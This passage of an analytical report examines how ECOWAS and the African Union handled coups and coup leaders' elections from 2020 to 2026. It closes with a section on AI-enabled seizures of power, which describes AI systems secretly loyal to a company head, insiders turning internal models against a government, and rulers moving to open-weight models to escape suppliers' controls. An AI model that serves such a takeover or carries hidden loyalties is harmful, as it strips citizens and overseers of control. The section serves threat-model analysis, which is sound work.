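ECOWAS suspended Burkina Faso and threatened economic sanctions, but never imposed them. The junta had asked for a 36-month transition. In July 2022, at the summit where it eased sanctions on Mali, ECOWAS accepted 24 months, which meant civilian rule by July 2024. Captain Ibrahim Traoré, who took power in a second coup that September, said he would respect the date. In May 2024 his government extended the transition by five years. Guinea's junta also settled for 24 months, in October 2022, and missed its deadline at the end of 2024.

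All three juntas therefore obtained about the same delay. Only Mali had gone through an embargo, and its promise was no more reliable than the others. The embargo may have achieved no more than a threat would have, or the threat may have worked on Burkina Faso because its rulers had seen the embargo on Mali.

### Niger, 2023 to 2024

When the presidential guard under General Abdourahamane Tchiani detained Bazoum on 26 July 2023, ECOWAS demanded his return to office, not an election. On 30 July it gave the junta a week to comply and threatened to use force. Members closed their borders, stopped trade and financial transactions and froze Niger's assets, and Nigeria cut off the electricity. Lorries carrying food and medicine to Niger waited at the Benin border, although ECOWAS had exempted food, medicine and power from its sanctions on Mali.

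The deadline passed on 6 August without an invasion. ECOWAS activated its Standby Force four days later, but Nigeria's Senate opposed a war, as did Algeria, Niger's northern neighbour. Mali and Burkina Faso promised to help defend the junta, which left ECOWAS split and its threat much weaker, as IPS Journal's *Not every crisis needs a gun* describes.

The sanctions did great damage. Niger cut its planned spending for 2023 by 40%, and by February 2024 it had missed more than $500 million in debt payments. Its economy grew by about 2% in 2023, whereas the World Bank had forecast almost 7% before the coup. The loss of foreign aid also contributed to the damage.

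On 19 August Tchiani offered a transition of no more than three years. ECOWAS refused because it still regarded Bazoum as president. For the same reason, Niger was the only coup state in the region that ECOWAS had not suspended by that November. ECOWAS suspended Niger in December, when it accepted that Bazoum had lost power and began asking for a short transition instead.

On 24 February 2024, ECOWAS reopened the borders, released Niger's assets and lifted the trade ban. It gave humanitarian reasons and repeated its demand for Bazoum's release. It seems to have received nothing in return. The junta did not free Bazoum, name an election date or agree to stay in the bloc, and in March 2025 Tchiani took office as president for five years. ECOWAS had earlier turned down his promise of a three-year transition. Judging by Mali and Burkina Faso, he might not have kept it, but it would have given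 ECOWAS a date to hold him to.

| Country | Date promised to ECOWAS | Pressure at the time | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali, 2020 | February 2022 | Borders and financial flows closed | Second coup, then no election |
| Mali, 2022 | February 2024 | Six months of economic sanctions | Postponed, then a five-year mandate for Goïta |
| Burkina Faso, 2022 | July 2024 | Suspension and a threat of sanctions | Transition extended by five years |
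| Guinea, 2022 | End of 2024 | Financial and individual sanctions | Presidential election a year late |
| Niger, 2023 | None agreed | Embargo, power cut and threat of war | Five-year term for Tchiani |

### The departure of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger

The three juntas signed a defence pact on 16 September 2023. Nine days later, Mali postponed its election. On 28 January 2024 the juntas announced that they were leaving ECOWAS, and less than four weeks later ECOWAS lifted most of its sanctions on Niger. The timing suggests that the announcement helped bring this about, since ECOWAS was trying to persuade the three to stay and would have struggled to do so while blockading Niger.

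Their departure took effect on 29 January 2025, after the year's notice that the ECOWAS treaty requires. The three countries had made up more than half of the bloc's territory and about a sixth of its population. They have formed a confederation, the Alliance of Sahel States.

Leaving ECOWAS gave the juntas an alternative to promising elections, because only a suspended government has to say when it will meet the conditions for getting its seat back. After announcing their exit, all three gave their leaders roughly five more years without an election. Leaving does not fully explain the delays, since Mali had already broken its promise four months before the announcement, but it reduced the consequences of breaking a promise.

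ECOWAS still has some leverage over Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger. Its coastal members can close their ports, and the three Sahel states still use the CFA franc and the central bank in Dakar. But the monetary union is a separate body, and they are three of its eight members. Another blockade would also reduce the coastal states' trade and could push the Sahel states closer to Russia, or to Morocco and Algeria as routes to the sea.

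ECOWAS has instead kept trade and travel with the three countries largely open. Its chief negotiator with them is now the former Guinean prime minister Lansana Kouyaté, whom Benin Web TV's *ECOWAS* (2026) lists among those at the July 2026 summit. Keeping the borders largely open is sensible for the people who live and trade across them, but it also gives the three juntas many of the benefits of membership without being bound by its rules on coups.

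### Force in The Gambia and Benin

ECOWAS did much better where neighbours were ready to fight and there was someone lawful to fight for.

In December 2016 Jammeh lost The Gambia's presidential election to Adama Barrow, conceded, and then changed his mind. His refusal to leave office was not a coup, but the 2001 Protocol also covers power "maintained" unlawfully. After mediation failed, Barrow took the oath at the Gambian embassy in Senegal on 19 January 2017, the day Jammeh's term ended, and troops led by Senegal crossed the border. The Gambian army did not resist, and Jammeh flew into exile two days later.

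Nobody had to negotiate an election date, because the election had already taken place. The Gambia is also tiny, and Senegal surrounds it on every side except the coast. In December 2025 ECOWAS accused Jammeh of breaching the terms of his asylum through his public statements, and insisted that the agreement made before he left did not protect him from prosecution, according to Agbakwuru (2025), in *ECOWAS cracks down on coups, warns Jammeh, reorders regional power structure*.

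On 7 December 2025, soldiers in Benin announced on state television that they had removed President Patrice Talon. Much of the army stayed loyal, and Talon, who remained free, asked for help. Nigerian aircraft struck the plotters the same day, and France also gave support. The coup attempt failed within hours. ECOWAS sent its Standby Force, with troops from Nigeria, Ghana, Côte d'Ivoire and Sierra Leone.

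Outsiders can seldom act fast enough to affect whether a coup succeeds, but Nigeria had aircraft within reach of Benin, and Benin's president could invite them in. The intervention may have helped to defeat this coup and to deter others, because officers elsewhere should be less willing to attempt one if they expect the same response.

Force has worked when used early against plotters who lacked the army's support, but it would be risky to expect that everywhere. In Niger, the plotters already held Bazoum, the rest of the army had joined them, and an invasion could have killed him. In Guinea-Bissau, ECOWAS had troops in the country when officers seized power in November 2025, but did not use them to reverse the coup.

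Intervention by neighbours can save an elected government within hours, but it also protects whoever is in office and does not oblige them to hold an open election. Benin's main opposition party had failed to get a candidate onto the ballot for the presidential election of April 2026, which went ahead after the coup attempt. Talon left office, and his finance minister, Romuald Wadagni, succeeded him.

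### The rules in 2026

ECOWAS discussed reform in 2026 but does not appear to have changed its rules on coups. The heads of state had raised the revision of the bloc's legal texts in December 2025, ahead of a special summit on regional integration, according to ECOWAS's *Communique final 68e session de la CEDEAO* (2025). At that summit, in July 2026, they adopted a declaration of commitment to integration. The short list of key decisions that ECOWAS (2026) published afterwards contains only two appointments. Senegal's president, Bassirou Diomaye Faye, became chairman, and General Birame Diop, a former head of Senegal's armed forces, became president of the Commission, the bloc's executive.

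Doumbouya attended because ECOWAS had lifted its sanctions on Guinea in January. He told the other leaders that the region had too often treated sanctions as a first reflex when they should be a last resort, according to Kossonou (2026) in *Cédéao*.

In the year's most important legal development, the ECOWAS Court of Justice ruled on 29 January that Togo's 2024 constitutional reform was an unconstitutional change of government. The reform ended direct presidential elections and moved most executive power to a new post, which Faure Gnassingbé, president since 2005, then took. According to Benin Web TV's *Togo* (2026), the judges noted that parliament had adopted the reform after its term expired. They relied on Article 23(5) of the African Charter, the clause on constitutional amendments that the African Union has been reluctant to use.

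The ruling neither annulled the reform nor imposed a penalty. The Court also refused to hear complaints under ECOWAS's 2001 Protocol, because only member states and the president of the Commission may bring them, according to Africanews' *CEDEAO* (2026). Opposition parties and human rights groups therefore cannot sue under the Protocol, though they have the strongest reasons to do so.

Campaigners quoted in Blueprint's *Sanction regime against violations of term elongation* blame Togo, Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire for blocking proposals to strengthen the rules on incumbents at the July 2022 summit. ECOWAS accepted new election dates from Mali and Burkina Faso at the same meeting. Juntas can point to that summit when they call ECOWAS a club for presidents.

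### Whether the sanctions were too harsh or too short

Critics argue that economic sanctions rally people behind the junta. Soumahoro holds that the sanctions damaged livelihoods, which turned many West Africans against ECOWAS and made it easier for them to support coup leaders "in the name of nationalism". A junta under blockade can also blame foreigners for high prices and late salaries.

The crowds in Bamako and Niamey are weak evidence that sanctions created support for the juntas. The junta called the protest in Mali, and many Malians had already welcomed the coup of 2020. Soumahoro includes Guinea among the countries where people rejected ECOWAS's measures in 2021, although ECOWAS had not closed Guinea's borders. Burkina Faso's rulers turned against ECOWAS and dropped their election date even though the country never faced an embargo. Hardship probably added to the hostility toward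 ECOWAS, but juntas could also stir it up in other ways.

The opposite criticism is that ECOWAS gave up too soon. The best support for this is Mali, where the sanctions had just won a much earlier election date and ECOWAS lifted them before seeing whether the junta would keep to it. Niger weakens the argument, because the sanctions there were harsher and lasted almost seven months, a little longer than in Mali, but obtained no date. Keeping them longer might have obtained one, or might only have impoverished more people.

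How ECOWAS would respond to a broken promise probably mattered more than the harshness or length of the sanctions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying in power beyond the promised date is worth 100 to a ruler, leaving is worth nothing, and renewed sanctions would subtract 150. He keeps his promise only if he thinks the chance of renewed sanctions is above two thirds. When Mali postponed its election in September 2023, ECOWAS did not restore the economic sanctions. It was already blockading Niger, and Mali had just joined Niger in a military pact. A ruler who foresaw this could safely promise any date ECOWAS would accept.

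ECOWAS could have tied the release of Mali's assets to steps towards the vote, such as registering voters and publishing a list of candidates, and agreed in advance to restore the sanctions if the junta missed one. Its communiqué of January 2022 had already promised to lift the sanctions gradually. But this approach works only while renewed sanctions would still do the ruler enough harm. If new partners and trade routes reduce that harm from 150 to 80, he gains by staying even when he is certain that the sanctions will return.

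## Coup leaders who stood for election and were readmitted, 2021 to 2026

Guinea regained its seats in ECOWAS and the African Union in January 2026 because Doumbouya had won an election, although the Union's eligibility rule should have barred him from running. Mahamat Déby of Chad and Brice Oligui Nguema of Gabon had already won elections despite the same rule, and the Union accepted all three men as elected presidents. African leaders wrote the rule after earlier coup leaders had gained respectability by winning elections, but it has not kept any coup leader off a ballot since 2020.

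### Chad, 2021 to 2024

President Idriss Déby of Chad died on 20 April 2021, and a military council under his son Mahamat suspended the constitution and promised civilian rule within 18 months. The African Union Peace and Security Council sent a fact-finding mission and, in a decision announced on 14 May, did not suspend Chad. Much of its *Communique* (2021) concerns security, including fighters attacking from Libya, Boko Haram's activity around Lake Chad, and the Chadian army's "pivotal role" in fighting terrorism in the region.

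The African Union required Chad's junta to complete the transition within 18 months, ruled out any extension, and called on the junta's members to honour their promise not to stand in the elections. In August 2021 it stated that they "shall not be eligible to be candidates", according to Amani Africa's *A moment of reckoning for the AU in Chad as interim leader*.

The junta broke both conditions. In September 2022, a commission of the country's national dialogue proposed extending the transition by two years and letting Déby run (Prensa Latina's *Chad´s national Reconciliation Dialogue proposes a prolonged transiti*). The Council had said it would accept no extension, but in May 2023 it took note of the 24-month extension, rejected any further one, and repeated its call for the transitional authorities to stay out of the elections (African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2023)).

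Déby stood anyway in the election of 6 May 2024 and won with 61% of the vote. His best-known opponent was his own prime minister, Succès Masra, an opposition leader who had fled Chad after security forces killed dozens of protesters in October 2022. Chad's junta was the first of the region's recent military governments to organise a vote (Ramadane 2024, *Chad interim president Deby and PM cleared for presidential election*).

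Chad's authorities had not wanted the Union to observe the election. Moussa Faki Mahamat, the chairman of the Union's Commission and a former foreign minister of Chad, did not comment on the result. His spokesperson explained in *Clarification* (Kalondo, 2024) that he could not do so without violating the Council's decisions, and that it was up to the Council "to decide on the fate of its decisions". The Council later congratulated Chad and listed it among the countries that had successfully held elections in early 2024, according to *Can AU's anti-coup norm survive a scenario in which the military leaders* (Dersso, 2025).

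The Council had declined at the start to impose its main penalty, suspension. To punish Déby's candidacy three years later, it would have had to suspend Chad while the country's army was still as useful as before.

### Gabon and Guinea, 2025 to 2026

The Council treated Gabon more strictly at first, suspending it on 31 August 2023, the day after the coup. Oligui Nguema promised a two-year transition and ended it early with a presidential election on 12 April 2025. He won about 90% of the vote in the provisional count and more than 94% in the final one.

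Council members had visited Gabon before the vote, and civil society groups warned them that it would entrench Oligui Nguema. Dersso finds no sign in the mission's report or the communiqué that followed that the members raised the eligibility rule, which the Council had at least stated in Chad's case. Oligui Nguema had meanwhile asked Côte d'Ivoire's president, Alassane Ouattara, to help get the sanctions lifted, according to TRT World's *African Union lifts sanctions against Gabon* (2025).

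The African Union Peace and Security Council readmitted Gabon 18 days after the election. Its *Communique from the 1277th meeting of the Peace and Security Council* (2025) congratulated Oligui Nguema and relied on Article 26 of the Charter, the Council's general power to lift sanctions, without mentioning Article 25(4), the eligibility rule. The communique also repeated the Council's call for the release of Ali Bongo, the president Oligui Nguema had overthrown. The Council had usually waited for detained leaders to be free before readmitting a country, but it did not wait in this case.

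Guinea was much slower. Doumbouya missed his agreed deadline with ECOWAS by a year. In September 2025, a referendum approved a constitution that let members of the junta stand for election and lengthened presidential terms. According to official results, he then won the presidency with 86.72% of the vote. APAnews reports the official turnout as 80.95%.

The Supreme Court confirmed the result on 4 January 2026. The next day Faki's successor at the Commission, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, sent Doumbouya his "warmest congratulations" (African Union (2026)). Faki had thought that the Council's decisions prevented him from commenting on Déby's election, but Youssouf did not consider himself bound by any such decision about Doumbouya. On 22 January Youssouf urged the Council to readmit Guinea (African Union, *AUC Chairperson informed AU Peace and Security Council members that Guinea has* (2026)), and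 it did so the same day.

The African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026) again cites Article 26 and leaves out Article 25(4). In it, the Council congratulates Doumbouya and also asks for work on the root causes of "the September 2021 unconstitutional change of government", which he led. Six days later, ECOWAS lifted its remaining sanctions, including those on individuals who took part in the coup (African Insider (2026)).

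| Country | Coup | First deadline for an election | Presidential election | Did the coup leader stand? | Result | Return to the African Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chad | 20 April 2021 | October 2022 | 6 May 2024 | Yes | Won with 61% | Never suspended |
| Guinea | 5 September 2021 | End of 2024, agreed with ECOWAS | 28 December 2025 | Yes | Won with 86.72% | 22 January 2026 |
| Gabon | 30 August 2023 | August 2025 | 12 April 2025 | Yes | Won with more than 94% | 30 April 2025 |
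| Madagascar | October 2025 | End of 2027 | None yet | Undeclared | None yet | Still suspended |
| Guinea-Bissau | 26 November 2025 | 6 December 2026 | Postponed to 26 November 2028 | No election yet | None yet | Still suspended |

### Guinea-Bissau, 2025 to 2026

Guinea-Bissau had already voted when its army took power. Both the incumbent, Umaro Sissoco Embaló, and his main opponent, Fernando Dias da Costa, claimed victory in the presidential election of 23 November 2025. The army announced its takeover on 26 November, just after both candidates had met the heads of the African Union and ECOWAS observer missions and assured them that they would accept the result (African Union, ECOWAS and West African Elders Forum (2025)).

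Soldiers detained Embaló and several election officials, and stopped the release of the results. The officers said they wanted to prevent bloodshed between the candidates' supporters. Dias accused Embaló of organising the coup to avoid defeat, which Embaló denied. The next day the army chief of staff, General Horta Inta-a, also known as Horta N'Tam, took an oath as head of a one-year transition, and Embaló left for Senegal.

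ECOWAS suspended Guinea-Bissau that night. The bloc's leaders demanded that the electoral commission publish the results, and rejected any arrangement that would perpetuate "the illegal abortion of the democratic process", according to Ulebor (2025), in *ECOWAS suspends Guinea-Bissau after coup*. The African Union suspended the country within two days. It also wanted the count completed, and threatened targeted sanctions if the junta kept interfering, according to Al Mayadeen English's *African Union Suspends Guinea-Bissau After Military Coup* (2025).

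Demanding that the junta let officials finish the count was better than demanding a new election date, because a finished count would have produced an elected president and left no transition to negotiate. But the results never appeared, and the junta set new presidential and legislative elections for 6 December 2026.

On 29 January 2026 Inta-a wrote to ECOWAS's chairman, offering Dias's group and the PAIGC, a large opposition party, three ministries and ten seats on the transitional council. He also said he had released all political prisoners, moved the PAIGC's leader from prison to house arrest, and dropped his demand that ECOWAS's stabilisation force leave the country. ECOWAS welcomed these concessions the next day and asked for the PAIGC leader's full release, according to Xibaaru's *Guinée-Bissau : la CEDEAO salue des avancées vers une transition politique inclusive* (2026). Within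 two months, ECOWAS had stopped demanding the result of the previous election and begun encouraging preparations for a new one.

In August voters approved a constitutional change that gave the president more powers. In October the prime minister, Ilídio Vieira Té, said that conditions were not right for a December vote but offered no other date, according to Reuters' *Guinea-Bissau delays elections, extending military-led transition a year after coup* (2026). On 26 November 2026, the first anniversary of the coup and ten days before the elections were due, Inta-a postponed them to 26 November 2028, extending the one-year transition to three years.

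In his decree, he cited a lack of technical, material and financial means and argued that a badly prepared vote would damage public confidence, according to AP's *Guinea-Bissau’s military junta postpones elections until 2028* (2026). The authorities also want to register voters again, hold the country's first municipal elections in 2027, cut the number of constituencies from 29 to 12 and shrink the National Assembly from 102 seats to 65. Enquête Plus' *La Guinée-Bissau et la CEDEAO au bord d’une escalade diplomatique* (2026) accepts that this work takes time but says the junta should have foreseen it when it drew up its first timetable.

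The objection seems right. Guinea-Bissau is poor and elections are expensive, but it had held a national vote three days before the coup. The junta chose to redraw the constituencies and shrink the Assembly, and an elected parliament could have decided on those changes later.

ECOWAS expressed "deep concern" about a "unilateral decision". It took note of the junta's reasons, offered to help with them, and asked Inta-a to reconsider and to work with Senegal, its mediator, on an "agreed, inclusive and realistic" timetable (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Guinée-Bissau : la CEDEAO demande de revoir la transition prolongée*, 2026). On 30 November Youssouf also asked the junta to reconsider, to set a timetable with clear and verifiable stages, and to release all political prisoners held without trial (Europa Press, 2026). Inta-a had reported releasing them all ten months earlier.

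Neither response included new sanctions, although both organisations had threatened them a year earlier. The request for a "realistic" timetable also leaves room to bargain over the date. If Senegal persuades Inta-a to hold the vote in late 2027, he will have doubled the transition he first promised, and ECOWAS can present the new date as a concession. Mali's junta gained two years in much the same way in 2022.

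### Madagascar since October 2025

Colonel Michael Randrianirina took power in Madagascar in October 2025, after an elite army unit joined youth protests over water and power cuts and President Andry Rajoelina fled. Randrianirina denies that this was a coup, because the constitutional court handed him the presidency. The court had also approved Rajoelina's takeover in 2009. Saeed and Weldemariam's *Unconstitutional Change After Constitutional Breakdown* points out that the Peace and Security Council suspended Madagascar on 15 October but the Southern African Development Community did not.

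The Union originally asked for both a civilian-led transitional government and free elections, according to Europa Press' *La Comisión Electoral de Madagascar fija un referéndum constitucional* (2026). It has since concentrated on the election. In February 2026 its envoy accepted a 24-month transition ending in a presidential vote, with Randrianirina still in charge (allAfrica, *Madagascar*, 2026). By May the Union was willing to lift the suspension only after that vote, according to allAfrica's *Afrique*.

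Randrianirina has often repeated his promise. In September he addressed the UN General Assembly and told UN radio that he was "a man of his word" and expected to hold an election in 2027. The electoral commission had proposed a constitutional referendum for June 2027 and a presidential election for that October, according to Africanews' *Madagascar presidential election scheduled for October 2027* (2026).

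By 10 November 2026 the government had not made any dates official. The constitutional court had just ruled in favour of holding the referendum first, so delaying it would probably delay the presidential election too. The churches running a national consultation on new institutions plan to finish it between March and May 2027, and Randrianirina admits that it is behind schedule (allAfrica's *Madagascar* (2026)). Finishing in May would leave only a few weeks to draft a constitution from its conclusions and explain it to voters before a June referendum.

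Colonel Randrianirina has not said whether he will stand for election in Madagascar. In November 2025 he told state television that it was up to the people to ask him to stand, and that he would withdraw if they thought he was not up to the job (Africanews' *Madagascar : le colonel Randrianirina annonce une concertation nationale* (2025)). A year later he avoided the question, while Marc Ravalomanana, the president Rajoelina ousted in 2009, said he was ready to run.

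### Whether readmission makes coups profitable

Dersso and Shewadeg of Amani Africa, a research organisation in Addis Ababa that follows the Council's work, argue that these readmissions encourage coups. They say a coup leader most wants recognition as a legitimate president, which Article 25(4) was meant to deny him. After Chad and Gabon, officers elsewhere could conclude that the Union will overlook the rule if they hold elections promptly. They call this a moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when they expect others to spare them the consequences.

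The argument has been a good prediction of how leaders already in power would act. Before Chad's election, Amani Africa warned that if the Council failed to apply the rule in Chad, it would be unable to apply it again. The leaders of Gabon and Guinea then stood for election, and the Council did nothing to stop them. This doesn't prove that they stood because of Chad. Aziz in Mauritania and Sisi in Egypt had already won elections after their coups, and a general who controls the state is unlikely to need a foreign example to consider running for president.

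Chad, Gabon and Guinea each held a referendum on a new constitution before the presidential election, and Madagascar plans to do the same. But juntas used this sequence long before 2021, including in Niger in 1999. The Council also asked Chad in 2021 to draft a "people-centred constitution", so a later junta could have been following the Union's advice.

Showing that readmission caused any new coup is much harder. Dersso and Shewadeg quote no plotter who mentions Chad or Gabon. Randrianirina came closest to such a statement in May 2026, when he said, after meeting several African leaders, that they were "lobbying" for support. One of those leaders was Denis Sassou Nguesso of Congo-Brazzaville, who had also taken power by force and later won an election. The remark shows that Randrianirina wanted to be readmitted, but he made it seven months after taking power, so it is weak evidence of what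 he expected beforehand.

The two successful coups since those elections also had obvious local causes. In Madagascar, soldiers sided with a large protest movement, and in Guinea-Bissau they interrupted the announcement of a disputed election result. These causes explain the timing of the coups better than the decision to attempt them, because an officer who sees an opportunity may still consider whether other governments will ever accept him. The inference is therefore plausible, but nobody has yet produced evidence from the plotters.

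The earlier example, which uses invented numbers, helps show how much the recent cases might matter. In that example, a coup succeeds with probability 0.6 and failure is worth −60. Success is worth 80 to a plotter who can stand in the election afterwards and 40 to one who has to leave. Between the Assembly's decision of 2010 and Chad's takeover, two coup leaders tried to become elected presidents. Outsiders kept Rajoelina off the ballot, but the Union accepted Sisi. An officer who judged by those two cases would put his own chance of standing at one half. Success would then be worth 60 to him, and the attempt would be worth 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 60 = 12.

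With Chad, Gabon and Guinea added, the Union has failed to enforce the rule against four coup leaders out of five. A successful coup is then worth 72 and an attempt about 19. If the Union had enforced the rule every time, an attempt would be worth nothing. On these numbers, the recent readmissions make a coup more attractive, but uneven enforcement before 2021 accounts for more than half of the rise from nothing to 19.

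The Union has rewarded late elections as well as quick ones. Gabon voted less than 20 months after its coup and Guinea more than four years after its own, yet after voting, Guinea waited only a week longer than Gabon for readmission. A junta that compares the two would learn that it must eventually hold an election, but that delay brings little penalty. Ten months after Guinea's readmission, Guinea-Bissau's junta postponed its own election. It may have drawn this lesson, though it could have had plenty of other reasons to stay in power.

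### The case for readmission

The Union loses influence over countries that it excludes for years. Saeed and Weldemariam find that after war broke out in Sudan, the country's suspension made it harder for the Union to deal directly with the people it needed for a political settlement. The Union began to engage them indirectly, through technical meetings and wider diplomatic forums, so it was working with Sudan's rulers while refusing to recognise them.

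Dersso thinks member states have tolerated breaches of Article 25(4) mainly because having so many countries suspended for so long makes it harder to organise a common response to other problems. Seven countries were under suspension at the end of 2025, and several of them were fighting jihadist groups that cross borders. He doubts that governments have changed their minds about the rule, since that would mean deliberately removing a reason for their own soldiers not to overthrow them.

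The African Union can cooperate with a government without readmitting it. At its February 2026 summit, which Doumbouya and Oligui Nguema attended, Youssouf promised "no tolerance" for unconstitutional changes of power. The Union also said that it would keep talking to the suspended governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, and announced a security platform for 18 countries (PressAfrik). If this cooperation works, the need to fight jihadists becomes a weaker reason to lift a suspension. However, it could also lead juntas to stop minding suspension.

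The best argument for accepting the elections in Gabon and Guinea is that the alternative may have been no election. A coup leader who cannot stand has less reason to hold a vote, and the rulers of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have given themselves five-year terms without one. An election at least commits a president to a fixed term under a written constitution and gives opponents an occasion to organise. It also lets outsiders press for further steps, as the Council did when it pressed both Gabon and Guinea for legislative elections.

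How much this is worth depends on the election. Voters in Guinea had little chance to remove Doumbouya, because his main rivals were in prison or exile. The Council asked for legislative elections in the same communiqués that lifted the suspensions. It could have got more in return for its approval by waiting until those elections had taken place, or in Gabon's case at least until Bongo was free. The organisation could also have accepted a coup leader's victory as unavoidable without congratulating him three weeks later.

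### Proposals to restore or revise the rule

Dersso and Shewadeg want the Council to publicly reaffirm Article 25(4), despite the cases in which it was not enforced. They expect the next coup leader who faces it to complain of double standards. They also want firmer action when incumbents rig elections or manipulate term limits, partly because soldiers use these abuses to present themselves as rescuers.

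Saeed and Weldemariam favour a broader revision. They think the Union needs clearer criteria for when constitutional order has returned and for whether coup leaders may take part in politics during a transition. It should then judge each transition by how inclusive it is, whether civilians control it, and whether there are credible guarantees against the army entrenching itself. This would suit a case like Madagascar, where many protesters welcomed the soldiers, better than a single ban. But a ban is easier to apply, because the Union can readily check whether a coup leader is on the ballot, while any junta can claim that its transition is inclusive.

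The Council itself has moved slowly. When it readmitted Gabon, it asked the Commission to study the causes of coups so that it could apply its rules "in a rational manner and a sense of equity". That could mean holding incumbents to the same standard as soldiers, or excusing more soldiers. On 27 July 2026 it welcomed its sanctions sub-committee's proposals for strengthening the sanctions regime, but the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026) does not describe them or mention who may stand for election.

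Madagascar will probably be the next test. The Council could state now, before anyone registers, that it will not lift the suspension if Randrianirina runs and wins. Enforcing this would be harder than it was against Rajoelina in 2013, when southern African states were united and donors were helping to pay for the vote. This time the regional bloc has not suspended Madagascar, and Randrianirina says the government will fund the elections from its own budget and turn to foreign partners only if necessary, according to allAfrica's *Madagascar*.

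## Who could enforce such a rule after a seizure of power that relied on AI

Outsiders kept Rajoelina off Madagascar's ballot in 2013 because he needed donors' money and neighbouring countries agreed with one another. A ruler who took power with the help of advanced AI might need much less from foreigners, and less from his own people. No known coup has relied on AI in this way, so any claim about how outsiders would respond is conjecture, though the treaties and laws they would have to use already exist.

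### What an AI-enabled seizure of power would be

In an AI-enabled seizure of power, a small group takes control of a state by using AI systems to do work that would otherwise need the cooperation of many people. The idea comes mainly from Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They use "coup" broadly to include military coups, self-coups and takeovers by the head of an AI company. They assume AI that outperforms the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking. In April 2025, they wrote that existing systems were too limited to help much with a coup.

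Even dictators need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse. In *46*, a podcast interview with Filan (2025), Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where dissatisfaction after a military coup became so widespread that the officers handed the country back to a more democratic government. Such refusal would matter much less if AI systems could do the jobs of the people who stopped cooperating.

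Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways someone could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could build systems that seem to serve the army or the government but are secretly loyal to him. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else. None of this would require automating the whole army, because coups have often succeeded with very few soldiers while the rest stood aside. In 1967, sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin.

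Some of these routes involve no soldiers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on AI that companies use internally before releasing it, describes a hypothetical scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's newest system. They begin using it for their own ends, and could turn it against an elected government either gradually or in a coup.

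Davidson and colleagues call the risk "alarmingly high" but think precautions could make it very low. Their estimate depends on AI becoming far more capable than it was when they wrote, and on governments and armies giving it control over important work.

### The part they give to foreign governments

Most of their proposals are meant to prevent a coup, and several involve foreign governments. AI developers should share information about their models with allied countries where possible. Foreign governments should be among those with access to any AI system that is very good at strategy but too risky to release to the public. Allies should ideally help oversee any single national AI project. Countries could also make some decisions jointly by treaty, as the United States, Britain and Canada did for nuclear weapons under the Quebec Agreement during the Second World War. Failing that, keeping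 AI development and chip production spread across several countries would give each of them some influence in practice.

According to a footnote on what happens after a coup, outsiders could prevent coup leaders who controlled only one state from making their rule permanent, whereas leaders who dominated the whole world could make it last. The footnote adds that states might have bound themselves by permanent treaties not to interfere. It addresses whether outsiders would be able to act, but does not specify what they would do, which could be anything from sanctions to war. Enforcement also depends on whether outsiders are willing to act. In Egypt in 2013, the United States was able to cut off aid but chose not to call the event a coup.

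### What enforcement depends on

The record of the existing rules suggests six conditions for outside enforcement:

- Outsiders can see that something has happened, which is harder with gradual erosion than with a coup.
- They agree on what to call it.
- The new rulers need something that outsiders can withhold, such as aid, trade or recognition.
- The enforcers are stronger than the target, as Senegal was in The Gambia.
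- There is time to act. The Council on Foreign Relations (2026) notes that coups often force American policymakers to respond quickly and with incomplete information, and that silence also sends a signal.
- Outsiders can check the result, for example by seeing who is on the ballot and who takes office.

Enforcement has sometimes worked when one of these conditions was weak, but an AI-enabled seizure of power could weaken several at once. The table applies the conditions to three hypothetical cases.

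| Condition | A state that rents its AI from abroad | A leading AI power | A company that controls its government informally |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visible event | Likely in a coup, less so in a self-coup | Likely in a coup, less so in a self-coup | Possibly none |
| An agreed label | As uncertain as today | Allies would have reasons to avoid one | No existing rule clearly fits |
| Need for outsiders | High | Low, and perhaps falling | High while it needs foreign customers |
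| Stronger enforcers | Yes | At most a rival power | Foreign regulators, for a time |
| Time to act | A supplier could act within days | Could run out if the country's lead grows | Plenty, but no obvious moment |
| A result to check | Partly, through the supplier | Very difficult | Very difficult |

### A state that rents its AI and computing

Suppose a president has automated much of his country's police, army and tax administration with AI that runs in a foreign company's data centres, and uses it to close parliament. He needs fewer of his own officials than Fujimori did, but he depends on the supplier. The supplier could have more leverage over him than donors had over earlier governments, because it might be able to switch off the systems that keep him in power in less than a day, while an aid cut takes months to drain a budget.

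In the invented example about ECOWAS, a ruler who gained 100 by staying in power kept his promise only if he thought the chance of renewed sanctions was above two thirds. If breaking the promise could instead lose him his AI, and that loss would subtract 400, he would keep the promise at any chance above one quarter. But he could first move half of the AI's work to his own computers, which would reduce the loss to 200 and raise the threshold to one half.

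A ruler who expected AI suppliers to cut him off would have good reason to move early to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and no supplier can switch off afterwards. He would still need new chips as the old ones failed or became outdated, so cutting off his chip supply would weaken him, but slowly, much as an arms embargo does.

There is a small precedent for a cloud company acting against part of a foreign state. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft relied on its own terms of service and did not need a treaty or a vote. The Guardian also reported that the unit had already moved its data and planned to use another provider. No coup was involved, but the case suggests that a company can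 cut off services quickly, and that this hurts the customer much less if a competitor will take them on.

A company could also be slow to act against a valuable customer, so its home government matters. The United States already requires licences for exports of advanced chips to many countries, and it could presumably extend such controls to a coup government, but it might not want to. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes the administration as "establishing global dominance through technology exports". Switching off a customer's AI would show other buyers that the same could happen to them, and Chinese suppliers could offer to take over. If they did, the ruler would have an outside sponsor, as the Sahel's juntas have in Russia.

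The supplier might be involved in the seizure. Davidson and colleagues include foreign adversaries among those who could insert secret loyalties into another country's AI. If the supplier had done this, the outsider best placed to enforce an anti-coup rule would have broken it.

### A leading AI power

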